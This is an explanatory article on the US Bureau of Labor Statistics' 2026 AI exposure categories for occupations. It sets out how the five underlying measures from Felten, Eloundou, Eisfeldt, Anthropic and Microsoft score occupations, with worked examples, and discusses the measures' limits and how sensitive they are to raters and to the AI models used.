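# The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' AI exposure categories for occupations

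## What the Bureau of Labor Statistics published

On 27 August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published a table that sorts occupations into four categories by their exposure to artificial intelligence (AI): low, moderate, high and very high. AI exposure is the extent to which an occupation's work matches what AI can do or what people already use it for. The table supplements the Bureau's employment projections for 2025 to 2035 and covers all 831 detailed occupations for which it publishes projections. The Bureau announced the table as "a new data product" in its news release, *Employment Projections* (2026). Unlike the projections, which estimate future employment, the exposure categories only rank occupations against one another.

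### The agency and its reasons

The Bureau, part of the Labor Department, is the main federal agency for statistics on work, pay and prices. In the 1884 Act that founded it, Congress directed it to "acquire and diffuse among the people of the United States useful information" about labor, and the Bureau still quotes this mandate in its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. Each year, its Employment Projections program estimates how employment in each industry and occupation would change over a decade under stated assumptions. Staff project the labor force, the whole economy and employment in each industry. They then divide each industry's jobs among occupations, using a table of the occupations each industry employs, and adjust the table where they expect new technology, demographic change or new business practices to shift the mix. The Bureau presents the result as a scenario of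 what would happen if its assumptions held, and says it is not meant as a forecast.

Federal law on workforce training requires national projections of this kind, and each state builds its own from them. Policymakers use both to decide which training to fund. The Bureau also publishes the figures in the Occupational Outlook Handbook, an online career guide that is its most widely used website. Students, parents, school counselors and people who have lost a job can look up an occupation's pay, required training and outlook there.

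The Bureau says the new table is meant to give people more information for planning their careers. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, the page that sets out the method, calls the employment effects of AI highly uncertain but says that possible effects are still an important part of career planning. The Bureau does not cite a law, order or outside request as a further reason for the table.

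The projections alone could not easily do this. The Bureau bases them on historical relationships and assumes that technology will advance at roughly its past pace. In a factsheet released the same day, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, it defends this assumption as having generally held up, partly because employers and workers need time to fit a new technology into their business. It concedes that AI might now cause technology to advance faster than before. But it adjusts its projections for AI only where it finds convincing evidence of a change, and it lacks such evidence for much of what people want to know about AI and their work. A separate table lets the Bureau publish something on the subject without changing the projections.

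In slides on its methods, the Bureau of Labor Statistics describes how the program's staff had already used exposure scores to narrow their research to the occupations AI was most likely to affect. They used scores by the computer scientist Edward Felten and colleagues, and later scores by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. Both sets are among the sources of the new table. The Bureau's warnings about the labels matter partly because a student who reads "very high" on a website may not look into the occupation any further, as an analyst using the scores this way would.

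The release also came during a wider federal effort to get better data on AI and work. According to the Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on the Bureau, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to study AI's effects on the labor market. Under the same plan, the Labor Department committed to launching a research hub that pools public and private data. Its *AI Workforce Hub* page lists 41 founding partners, including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Walmart. The day before the Bureau published its table, Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026) quoted acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling on why the department wanted such partners: "the government does not have the data." The Bureau built the exposure categories from five pieces of outside research that anyone could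 get for free, not from company data obtained under the new agreements.

### Tasks, occupations and exposure

Every exposure measure simplifies a job into a list of items to compare with AI one at a time. All five of the Bureau's sources take their lists from O*NET, the Labor Department's database of each occupation's tasks, abilities and work activities. A group of economists who wrote to the government in September 2025 called O*NET a critical resource for this kind of research (*Leading Economists Call for More Data on AI and Jobs*, 2025).

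The occupations come from the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), the official US list. Each occupation has a code, and the first two digits mark its major group. For example, 15 stands for computer and mathematical occupations, and 27 for arts, design, entertainment, sports and media. The projections program's own list follows the 2018 edition. The Bureau is leading a revision for 2028.

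A researcher with a list of an occupation's tasks can ask whether AI could do or help with each one. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Jobs* (2025) gives the general rule that the more of an occupation's tasks AI can perform, the more exposed its workers are. *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) uses the example of a plumber. AI software can answer a customer's inquiry, suggest possible causes of a leak, prepare a quote and schedule the visit, but it cannot enter an unfamiliar building, reach a damaged pipe in a confined space and repair it safely. The plumber therefore has some exposure, though not much.

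Research on the subject distinguishes automation, in which AI does a task in a worker's place, from augmentation, in which AI helps a worker do the task. In the same case, software that answers the customer's inquiry without any person taking part is automation, while a list of possible causes that the plumber reads on a phone before looking at the pipe is augmentation. Either can raise an occupation's exposure, but they may have opposite consequences for the worker. The Bureau states that its categories do not distinguish between them.

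The Bureau combined five sources on whether AI can do particular tasks. Three give theoretical exposure, which people or an AI model judge from a description of the task. These are by Felten, Raj and Seamans; Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock; and Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang. The other two give usage-based exposure, which the Bureau calls "observed exposure", by matching records of what people have asked AI to do with tasks. These are by Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, and by Tomlinson and colleagues of Microsoft, which makes Copilot.

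The word "observed" can mislead. The companies observed requests, and the Bureau warns that these records do not directly show whether workers in a given occupation used AI on the job. For example, when a shopkeeper asks Claude to repair the shop's website, the request counts as evidence about web developers even though no web developer was involved.

### What "low" and "very high" mean

The Bureau describes only its lowest and highest categories, "low" and "very high." "Low" generally means that an occupation's requirements do not match well with what AI models can currently do, and that nobody has observed large language models (LLMs) performing many of its tasks. LLMs are AI models trained on text that answer questions and carry out written instructions. "Very high" generally means that AI can complete or assist with a larger fraction of the occupation's tasks than in other occupations,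 and that LLMs have already performed some of those tasks. The Bureau does not describe the two categories in between, "moderate" and "high."

According to Nordqvist, firefighters, dental hygienists, and maids and housekeeping cleaners are in the low category, while web developers, customer service representatives and personal financial advisors are in the very high category. The split is roughly between physical work and computer work, partly because most of the sources chosen deal with language models and leave out even AI that makes images and video. Nordqvist reasonably concludes that the categories are better evidence about AI software than about whether a robot could take over physical work.

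Both definitions are easy to meet. An occupation can be in the very high category when LLMs have performed only "some" of its tasks, and the definition sets no minimum share. Placing financial advisors in that category, for example, does not mean that AI can do most of their work.

The word "currently" refers to AI from before the labels were issued. The Bureau notes that its theoretical sources are based on what AI could do by mid-2023 at the latest, and that its records of AI use end in 2025. A "low" label issued in August 2026 therefore means a poor match with AI that was, in part, three years old.

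The Bureau says that its categories are relative and imply no absolute level of exposure. Its method confirms this, because it converts every score into a percentile rank, the share of occupations whose score is strictly lower, before it forms the groups. The definition of "low" as a poor match with what AI can do is somewhat at odds with this, since it sounds like an absolute statement about an occupation, such as dental hygienists, that would hold regardless of how other occupations scored.

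For example, a hypothetical economy might have only four occupations, one in each category. AI can help with 10 percent of the tasks in the first, 30 percent in the second, 50 percent in the third and 70 percent in the fourth. A year later, a better model adds 20 percentage points to each.

| Category | Tasks AI can help with, first year | Tasks AI can help with, second year | Percentile rank, both years |
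|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 30% | 0 |
| Moderate | 30% | 50% | 0.25 |
| High | 50% | 70% | 0.5 |
| Very high | 70% | 90% | 0.75 |

In this example, AI has improved equally at every job, so no category changes. But AI can now do three times as much of the low-category occupation's work as it could a year before, so that occupation is now as exposed as the moderate one was then. An occupation could even drop a category while AI got better at its work, if AI improved faster at the work of all the others. If the Bureau publishes a second edition of the table using the same method, comparing the labels will not show whether AI has advanced in the meantime.

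### What the Bureau says a category is not

The Bureau lists several limits with the table, including that an exposure category does not forecast employment growth or decline, wages, or productivity. The category also does not estimate the probability that AI will come into use in an occupation or how many workers AI will replace.

The Bureau says that employment will not necessarily decline in occupations with high or very high exposure, and that occupations with low exposure are not necessarily safe from AI or later technology. TechInformed points out that customer service representatives and web developers are both in the very high category, yet the Bureau projects that employment will fall 5 percent for customer service representatives and grow nearly 4 percent for web developers.

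The other disclaimers follow from what the sources contain. Someone who rates a task as one an LLM could speed up is judging what is possible. Whether an employer buys the software depends on its price, the law, what customers will accept and many other things that task lists leave out. The effect on productivity depends on how much of the working day the task takes up, and the effect on wages depends on all of this and the supply of workers.

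It is even harder to tell from a task list whether workers will be replaced. The Bureau says that all five sources treat an occupation as a set of independent tasks and ignore bottlenecks, which are tasks that hold up all the others. For example, Nordqvist observes that software that writes the plumber's quote does not replace the plumber if a trained person must still carry out the repair and check it.

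The Bureau made the categories for career planning, but it says they do not show whether the jobs will be there, what they will pay, or whether AI will take them over, which is nearly everything a person planning a career would most like to know. The categories still have a narrower use. Someone choosing between dental hygiene and web development can learn which occupation's daily work AI is more likely to affect, then turn to the projections and the Handbook for the rest.

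The News International's *High-paying jobs booming despite heavy AI exposure* (2026) opened by saying that the Bureau had measured which jobs AI touches most and "whether that's actually shrinking hiring." The Bureau's table contains no measure of hiring, and the Bureau states that the product does not measure effects on employment. The article later repeats the Bureau's warning that very high exposure does not mean a job is at risk.

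In *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*, California's Employment Development Department welcomed the categories as another tool for seeing where tasks, and possibly employment, may change, and said it is working to combine such measures with its own employment data. It had already launched a tracker with the California Policy Lab in July 2026. The tracker follows unemployment claims among workers in occupations with different levels of AI exposure. This is a better way to use exposure measures, because they only sort workers into groups and the evidence about lost jobs comes from the claims.

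## Ratings of what AI could do in each occupation

The raters for the Bureau's three theoretical sources worked from short O*NET descriptions and did not test an AI system on any occupation's work. This method is quick enough to cover hundreds of occupations, but the raters' knowledge of the work and of AI limits how accurate the scores can be.

### Ten kinds of AI and 52 abilities

The oldest of the three sources, *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2021), predates ChatGPT and uses abilities instead of tasks. It compares the 52 abilities that O*NET uses to describe occupations, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness, with ten applications of AI: strategy games such as chess, real-time video games, image recognition, answering questions about images, image generation, reading comprehension,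 language modeling, translation, speech recognition and recognizing musical tracks. The ten applications came from a list kept by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights nonprofit, which had recorded progress in each since 2010.

Felten and his coauthors then surveyed gig workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, about how each application related to each ability. Each of the 520 pairs of an application and an ability received a score between 0 and 1 based on the answers. An ability's exposure is the sum of its ten scores, so an ability that scored 0.5 with every application would have an exposure of 5.

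An occupation's score is a weighted average of the exposure of its abilities. O*NET rates how important each ability is in an occupation and at what level the occupation needs it, which the paper calls prevalence. The weight is the product of the two:

occupation score = sum of (ability exposure × importance × prevalence) ÷ sum of (importance × prevalence)

For chief executives, oral comprehension and oral expression have heavy weights, while static strength has none because O*NET puts its prevalence at zero.

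The division makes a large difference for some occupations. Surgeons need many physical and mental abilities, while physicists rely on fewer, mostly cognitive ones. Before the division, surgeons had the third-highest total of all occupations and physicists the fourth. After it, surgeons ranked 387th of 774 and physicists 61st.

Genetic counselors, financial examiners and actuaries had the highest scores, and dancers had the lowest. Felten and colleagues attribute most of the variation to cognitive abilities. Surgeons and slaughterhouse workers both need dexterous hands, but surgeons also have to reason through problems, so they rank at the 52nd percentile and slaughterhouse workers at the 2nd. Sight, hearing and speech also affect the scores. Accountants and mathematical technicians depend equally on cognitive abilities, but accountants rank at the 99th percentile and technicians at the 68th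 because nearly all of the accountants' other abilities are sensory.

The gig workers who answered the survey may know little about the subject, but Felten and his coauthors found much the same pattern in the answers of respondents with graduate degrees, or with degrees in computer science or engineering. A more basic limit is that the survey asked only whether an application is related to an ability. Someone can correctly answer that speech recognition is related to oral comprehension without knowing how well a machine does it.

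After ChatGPT came out, *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) recalculated the scores using only language modeling and dropped the other nine applications. Telemarketers moved to the top of the list, but the new scores had a correlation of 0.979 with the old ones. Removing applications such as video games and image recognition had so little effect that the method must mostly measure how far an occupation depends on mental rather than physical abilities. The 2021 scores, which the Bureau uses, may therefore go out of date slowly, but they would also barely change if AI gained an important new skill.

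### Could a language model halve the time?

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) used a more demanding test. They asked whether access to an LLM would let a worker do a task in at most half the time, at equal quality. They applied this test to 19,265 tasks from O*NET and 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are more general descriptions that several occupations can share. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

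The raters had to imagine a worker of average skill with a laptop and OpenAI's most powerful model. Quality counts as equal if whoever receives the work would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. Each task goes into one of three classes:

- E0, no exposure: an LLM would not halve the time, or would make the result worse. An inspector's task of cleaning and repairing faulty products belongs here, because more than half of it requires hands.
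- E1, direct exposure: an LLM in an ordinary chat window would halve the time. Translating, editing and summarizing medium-length documents are examples.
- E2, exposure through software: a chat window would not be enough, but it is easy to imagine software built on an LLM that would halve the time. An example is a program that searches a company's own records.

The raters also had a class E3, for tasks that needed an AI able to view or create images. Eloundou and her coauthors merged E3 into E2 in all their results.

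They call the 50 percent threshold "somewhat arbitrary." It was easy for raters to apply, and they set it high because they expected real savings to be smaller than the raters' estimates. A tool that saved a third of the time on every task in an occupation would therefore leave the occupation with a score of zero.

People and a language model both applied the test. The human raters were the researchers themselves and contractors who had experience reviewing the output of OpenAI's models. They knew LLMs well, but they came from a narrow range of occupations and mostly rated work activities without knowing which occupation was involved. This matters for an activity such as "execute sales or other financial transactions", which covers both a casino cashier who cashes checks at a counter and an online merchant who confirms orders by e-mail.

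The model, an early version of GPT-4, rated every task together with its occupation. The researchers adjusted its instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of human ratings, so its agreement with the human raters is partly a result of that adjustment.

The third theoretical source, a study of generative AI and the value of companies, reuses this test. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang had GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker OpenAI model than GPT-4, use the test to sort O*NET tasks. They gave directly exposed tasks full weight and tasks that needed extra software half weight, then combined the tasks into a score for each occupation. The Bureau lists no human raters for this source.

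Two of the three theoretical sources therefore share a test and a list of tasks, so they are likely to share mistakes. If O*NET's list leaves out something that everyone in an occupation has to do, both will omit it. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that if tasks are not a valid picture of how people work, their analysis "would largely be invalidated."

### Credit for software that nobody has built

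A task in E2 is exposed only if somebody builds the software, so Eloundou and colleagues calculated three scores for each occupation that give E2 tasks different weights. The alpha score counts only E1 tasks. The beta score adds E2 tasks at half weight, because building and introducing the software takes further investment. The zeta score counts E1 and E2 tasks equally. Each score was calculated once from people's ratings and once from GPT-4's, which gives six measures. The Bureau combines them by taking the median of each occupation's six percentile ranks.

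For example, a hypothetical office manager at a medical clinic has five equally important tasks.

| Task | Class | E2 counts 0 | E2 counts ½ | E2 counts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters to patients | E1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer questions from the clinic's records | E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Look up this month's insurance rules | E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Summarize very long case files | E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
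| Greet patients at the desk | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score for the occupation | | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The score goes from 0.2 to 0.8 with no change in the job or the AI. The order of occupations can change too. Suppose a court interpreter also has five tasks, of which two are written translations in E1 and three are courtroom tasks in E0. The interpreter scores 0.4 however E2 tasks are counted. That makes the interpreter more exposed than the office manager if E2 tasks count for nothing, but less exposed if they count for half.

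The scores depend heavily on how much weight E2 gets. On the human ratings, the average occupation scored 0.14 on alpha, which counts only E1; 0.30 on beta, which gives E2 half weight; and 0.46 on zeta, which counts E2 in full. GPT-4's averages were 0.14, 0.34 and 0.55. By the human ratings, the share of US workers in occupations with more than half of their tasks exposed was 3 percent under alpha and up to 49 percent under zeta. The study's best-known figure, 19 percent, is the share under beta.

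Survey researchers, writers and translators had the highest exposure on the human beta scores. Neither the human raters nor GPT-4 found any exposed tasks in 34 occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and professional athletes. Exposure generally rose with pay. It was higher in occupations that rely on programming and writing, and lower in those that rely on science and critical thinking.

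The researchers gave the tasks that O*NET calls "core" twice the weight of "supplemental" ones but did not otherwise weight tasks by importance. This led to some odd scores, and they mention that barbers came out with reasonably high exposure. A barber's few office tasks can raise the score by much more than their share of working time would justify.

### How well the raters agreed

Eloundou and colleagues published how often GPT-4 and the human raters gave a task the same label. Those percentages are hard to judge alone, because two raters who both label most tasks "not exposed" will often agree by chance. The third column below gives the agreement expected if the human raters and GPT-4 had each assigned labels at random, in the proportions they actually used.

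| What counts as exposed | Actual agreement | Agreement by chance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 only | 80.8% | about 75% | 0.22 |
| E1, with E2 at half weight | 65.6% | about 39% | 0.59 |
| E1 and E2 equally | 82.1% | about 50% | 0.65 |

People and GPT-4 agreed fairly well on whether an LLM could help with a task, with or without extra software, but little better than chance on whether a chat window would be enough (E1). The published figures imply that GPT-4 rated as E1 only about a third of the tasks that people did. Yet both put about 15 percent of tasks in E1, so comparing only the totals would make their agreement look almost perfect.

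GPT-4's ratings were not fully consistent either. When the researchers slightly reworded its instructions, it gave 76 percent of the tasks the same class as before.

The human raters and GPT-4 agreed more closely on whole occupations than on single tasks, because errors on single tasks partly cancel out. Agreement was still weak near the top of the scale. With E2 counted in full, every task was exposed in 15 occupations according to the human ratings and in 86 according to GPT-4's.

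The researchers did not study the disagreements closely, but they noticed a few kinds of task that could be hard to label even for a rater who knew exactly what an LLM can do. Some, such as negotiations, would require several people to change their habits before AI could save any time. Others, such as counseling, require human judgment by law or custom. For others, such as making reservations, good software already existed.

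### Newer models, same test

Even leading AI models can disagree widely about the same tasks. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three such models apply the same test to each task. The highest of the three average exposure scores was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57 percent.

Economists often use exposure scores to compare how more and less exposed workers or places fare over time, and attribute the difference to AI. Yin and colleagues also showed that the results of such comparisons can depend on which model rated the tasks. For individuals, the largest estimated effect was 2.4 times the smallest. For counties, one model's ratings gave a statistically significant negative effect and another's gave a positive one that was not significant.

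The Bureau's categories have some protection from overly generous ratings, because a model that inflates every occupation's score equally leaves their ranks unchanged. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) offers some evidence that the ranking of occupations varies less between models than the level of their scores. In that study, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 rated 17,951 pairs of an occupation and a task on a different question, about what AI could learn through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The level of exposure depended on the model, but all three sets of scores had a correlation of about 0.92 with the beta scores from 2023. When the comparison left out tasks that need physical work, the correlation fell to around 0.4. The close match therefore comes largely from the divide between physical and desk work, and is weaker evidence that the ranking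 among desk jobs would hold up.

In the most thorough attempt to redo the 2023 ratings, *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to rate all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O*NET. They kept the time-halving test and the same classes but updated the description of the AI to match 2026 systems. In the main version, each model also received up to five passages from recent news and research, along with survey data on working conditions in the occupation. It then split the task into steps and based its rating on the steps that take up most of the time.

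GPT-4 put 41 percent of tasks in the classes that depend on extra software or image capabilities, while the seven newer models put only 12 to 24 percent there. Six of the seven also put more tasks in E1 (directly exposed) than GPT-4 did. Some of the changes look like corrections. GPT-4 rated two tasks as directly exposed that the new ratings put in E0 (not exposed): flight attendants announcing delays, and phlebotomists explaining to patients how they will draw blood. An LLM can write the words for either task, but the worker still has to be there to say them.

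Whether the new ratings counted more workers as exposed than the old ones depended on how much credit E2 received. The table gives the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations that scored above 0.5. The last column uses ratings for which Mouchel and colleagues weighted the seven models to better match records of what people use Claude for.

| Weight on E2 | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | Seven models, 2026 | Seven models, fitted to Claude use |
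|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The number of exposed workers is higher in both 2026 versions than in the 2023 ratings if only direct exposure counts, and far lower if E2 counts in full. If E2 gets its usual half weight, the number is higher in one version and lower in the other.

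Mouchel and his coauthors conclude that no data can settle the right weight, because it depends on what the index is for. This seems right, since a student choosing a career that may last forty years has good reason to count software that someone could build in the next five, while an agency with money to retrain workers this year has less. The Bureau made its categories for career planning, which is an argument for giving E2 substantial credit, though the Bureau does not give this as a reason for its choice of measures.

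The instructions affected the results as much as the weight did. At half weight and without the fitting to Claude use, the same seven models put 69.0 million workers above 0.5 when given only the task and its occupation, but 39.0 million when also given the news passages, survey data and step-by-step procedure.

For the Bureau's purposes, the order of occupations matters more than these totals. At half weight, the fitted 2026 scores and the 2023 scores ranked occupations in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. With direct exposure (E1) alone, the correlation was only 0.54. This is consistent with the earlier disagreement between GPT-4 and the human raters over what belongs in E1. Two of the six measures that the Bureau takes from Eloundou and colleagues count only E1.

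There is also some evidence that GPT-4's distinction between E1 and E2 did little to predict later use. Mouchel and colleagues took the tasks that GPT-4 had placed in either class and tested how well GPT-4's ratings and the 2026 ratings identified the ones people later used Claude for. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-4's ratings scored 0.54. The 2026 ratings scored between 0.64 and 0.67, which is better but still not impressive.

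The new ratings also have weaknesses. The seven models are fairly small, but they rated what larger and more capable systems could do. The news passages cover offices much better than building sites or hospital wards. No outside group of people checked the labels. The models, the instructions and the description of AI all changed together, so nobody can say how much of the difference from 2023 is due to progress in AI. The ratings are good evidence that exposure scores are sensitive to researchers' choices, but weaker evidence that any particular occupation's new score is correct.

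### AI since mid-2023

All three theoretical sources assume AI from mid-2023 or earlier. The instructions to the 2023 raters described an AI that could take in about 2,000 words at a time and had no information about the past year unless the user supplied it. Summarizing a longer document or looking something up on the internet therefore belonged in E2, the category for tasks that would need new software.

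Mouchel and colleagues told their raters that, as of 2026, AI agents can plan and carry out multi-step work, browse the web, fill in forms, edit documents and spreadsheets, and manage a worker's e-mail and calendar. They can also use a company's internal systems through an ordinary browser if the worker has access. They still need custom software for work that depends on close integration with a company's databases, and they cannot do manual work.

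Some of the software that raters had to imagine in 2023 is now a standard part of AI products, so half credit is too little for the tasks that needed it. In the version fitted to Claude use, the 2026 ratings moved 18 percent of GPT-4's E2 tasks up to direct exposure, including preparing legal briefs and gathering data on competitors' prices. But not all of the old ratings were too low. The 2026 ratings moved 41 percent of GPT-4's E2 tasks down to no exposure, including presenting a case to a jury and inspecting a construction site.

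The changes were also very uneven, so the age of the ratings affects the order of occupations too:

| Occupation | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | Seven models, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|
| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| General pediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |

These are among the largest changes, and some may be errors in the new ratings. Court reporters, for example, produce written records of speech, which AI does quite well, so their drop to 0.21 is hard to accept without a closer look. The changes for paralegals and market research analysts are more convincing, because much of their work is finding and analyzing current documents, which the AI described in the 2023 instructions could not do unaided. The Bureau's theoretical ranks probably place these two occupations too low.

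The focus on language also affects occupations that work with images and video. The 2021 scores cover images, but they are based on a general link between image software and human abilities, not on a test of what the software can produce. The 2023 ratings counted image capabilities only in the software-dependent class, where raters had to assume a system that could not take in video, so they did not cover a film editor's main work.

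New records of AI use will not fully replace the 2023 ratings, because Anthropic counts a task in its usage-based score only if it was rated as exposed that year.

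## Records of what people use Claude and Copilot for

Anthropic and Microsoft can see what people ask their AI products to do, so their scores depend less on raters imagining what AI could do. The researchers score an occupation by matching these requests to its O*NET tasks or activities, so the scores still depend on who uses each company's products and how much use the researchers require before counting a task or activity.

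### How Anthropic scores an occupation

In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic introduced a coverage score called "observed exposure". It estimates how much of an occupation's working time goes to tasks that people already use Claude for, giving more weight to automated uses.

The score draws on conversations on the Claude.ai website and on traffic through Anthropic's application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to Claude. For example, a shop's customer service program might pass each complaint to Claude and send back the answer without anyone opening a chat window. A classifier assigns these requests to O*NET tasks. The researchers then calculate the score in four steps:

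1. They keep only tasks with a rating of at least 0.5 from Eloundou and colleagues, which means that an LLM could halve the time, alone or with extra software.
2. Of these, they count a task as covered only if it has at least 100 work-related observations in the Claude data.
3. They give a covered task full weight if its use is fully automated and half weight if people use Claude only as a helper. Mixed use falls in between.
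4. They average the results over all the occupation's tasks, weighted by the estimated share of working time that each takes.

As a formula:

coverage score = sum of (share of working time × covered × use weight)

Here "covered" is 1 for a task that passes both tests and 0 for any other, and the use weight runs from 0.5 to 1. A hypothetical hotel reservations clerk might have four tasks:

| Task | Share of time | 2023 rating | Enough work use? | Use weight | Contribution |
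|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer guests' e-mails | 40% | 1 | Yes | 1 | 0.40 |
| Write offers for group bookings | 20% | 1 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Update bookings in the hotel's system | 25% | 0.5 | No | – | 0 |
| Show guests to meeting rooms | 15% | 0 | No | – | 0 |
| Coverage score | | | | | 0.50 |

The clerk's coverage is 50 percent. With the same shares of time, the 2023 ratings alone would give 72.5 percent. If enough people elsewhere began using Claude to update bookings, the clerk's coverage would rise by 12.5 to 25 percentage points, even if nothing had changed at the hotel. Once a task passes the minimum, further use adds nothing, so a task with 100 observations counts as covered in the same way as a task with a million.

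The first step makes the coverage score partly theoretical. If the 2023 raters wrongly decided that an LLM could not help with a task, Claude use for that task doesn't count toward the score, however much there is. So far this excludes little, because tasks rated zero account for only 3 percent of the Claude use in Anthropic's four previous usage reports. But the 2023 test still affects three of the Bureau's sources, this one and the two theoretical ones that share it.

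The usage records can still correct the ratings in the other direction, by showing that people don't use Claude for a task that an LLM could supposedly speed up. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorizing drug refills and giving prescription information to pharmacies as fully exposed, but Anthropic had not observed Claude doing this. Massenkoff and McCrory think the rating is probably right anyway. They suggest that legal limits or the need for particular software or human review can keep a feasible task out of the records.

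### Three-quarters for programmers, zero for bartenders

Computer programmers have the highest coverage, at 75 percent, which fits other evidence that people use Claude heavily for coding. Customer service representatives come second. Data entry keyers are also near the top, at 67 percent, because much of the use of Claude for their main task, reading documents and entering the data, is automated.

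Coverage averages 33 percent for computer and mathematical occupations as a group, compared with 94 percent in the theoretical ratings. Anthropic presents this gap as evidence that AI is used for far less than it could already do.

The 33 percent understates the share of working time that the covered tasks take up, because tasks for which people use Claude only as a helper get half weight. That share would be 33 percent if all the use were automated and 66 percent if Claude were only a helper in every task. The true share must lie between these, so part of the gap between 33 and 94 percent comes from the half weight rather than a lack of use.

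At the other end, 30 percent of workers are in occupations with zero coverage, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards, bartenders and dishwashers. An occupation scores zero when none of its tasks passed the tests, but people in it may still use Claude. A bartender may well ask it for a cocktail recipe, for example. The score also can't show which of these occupations are more exposed than others, because they all score zero.

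### How Microsoft scores an occupation

Microsoft's applicability score is based on older records and broader categories of work. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 200,000 US conversations from January to September 2024 with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot since renamed Microsoft Copilot. Half were a random sample of all conversations, and half were a random sample of those in which the user gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers did most of their analysis on the first half, because people who rate a chatbot's answers may not be typical users.

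They matched the conversations to O*NET's 332 "intermediate work activities", such as responding to customer inquiries or programming computer systems. Most of these activities are part of many occupations, so if Copilot can explain technical details to one user, they count this as evidence about every occupation in which people explain technical details.

The researchers also separated the user's goal from what the AI did. When someone asks for help with a broken computer, the user's goal is to resolve a computer problem, while the AI's action is to advise someone on using technology. The goal is evidence that AI can assist people who fix computers, and the action is evidence that it can do some of the work of people who give technical advice. In 40 percent of conversations, the user's goals and the AI's actions had no activity in common.

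GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared each conversation with all 332 activities and found an average of about three user goals and six AI actions. For each activity, the researchers then calculated three figures, separately for goals and actions:

- Frequency is the activity's share of all Copilot use, with each conversation divided equally among its activities. An activity counts only if its share is at least 0.05 percent, or one part in 2,000.
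- The completion rate is the share of the activity's conversations in which the AI completed the user's task, in the judgment of a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini.
- Scope is the share of its conversations in which Copilot showed that it could help with, or do, at least a moderate part of all the work that the activity includes.

Each activity also has a weight for its importance in the occupation, which the researchers derived from O*NET's ratings of tasks. The formulas are:

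user-goal score = sum of (1 if frequency ≥ 0.05%, otherwise 0) × completion × scope × weight

applicability score = (user-goal score + AI-action score) ÷ 2

The AI-action score uses the same formula as the user-goal score, with one adjustment for physical work.

Suppose a museum guide's job is 60 percent explaining exhibits, 20 percent researching the collection and 20 percent leading groups through the building. Copilot users often want to explain or research things, and Copilot completes 90 percent of each kind of request. Its scope is 0.5 for explaining and 0.6 for research. Leading groups is too rare in the records to count. The guide's user-goal score is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 0.38. If the AI-action score is 0.30, the applicability score is 0.34.

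A score that looks low can still be among the higher ones. Even if every activity in an occupation passed the threshold, the occupation would score only 0.45 with completion rates of 90 percent and a scope of 0.5. Media and communication workers, the highest of the smaller occupational groups that the researchers list, average 0.38, which therefore does not mean that AI can do 38 percent of their work.

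### One part in 2,000

The frequency threshold accounts for most of the difference between occupations. In the first version of the study, the share of work in activities above the threshold ranged from 11 percent in farming, fishing and forestry to 64 percent in computer and mathematical occupations. Average completion rates varied less, from 80 to 94 percent, as did average scope, from 0.38 to 0.51.

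Tomlinson and colleagues chose 0.05 percent because it left the fewest occupations with either none or all of their activities above the threshold, which makes the score more useful for comparing occupations. They found that other thresholds ranked occupations in much the same order but gave them very different scores, which is a good reason for the Bureau to use the ranks and ignore the scores' levels.

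The threshold can still produce implausible scores, because it depends on how common an activity is among all Copilot users, not on how much the people who do it for a living use AI. Legal support workers, most of whom are paralegals, average only 0.06 for how applicable a chatbot is to their work. Cooks and food preparation workers average 0.15, and baggage porters, bellhops and concierges average 0.30, five times the score for legal support workers.

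The researchers explain that specialized occupations can score low because few people do their activities, so those activities rarely appear in the records even where an LLM would be well suited to them. This probably explains the low score for paralegals. Mouchel and colleagues' newer ratings put paralegals among the more exposed occupations, which seems more plausible. The opposite error affects passenger attendants and school bus monitors, who scored fairly high in the first version of the study because their work includes providing information. Copilot often provides information too, but not in the settings where they work.

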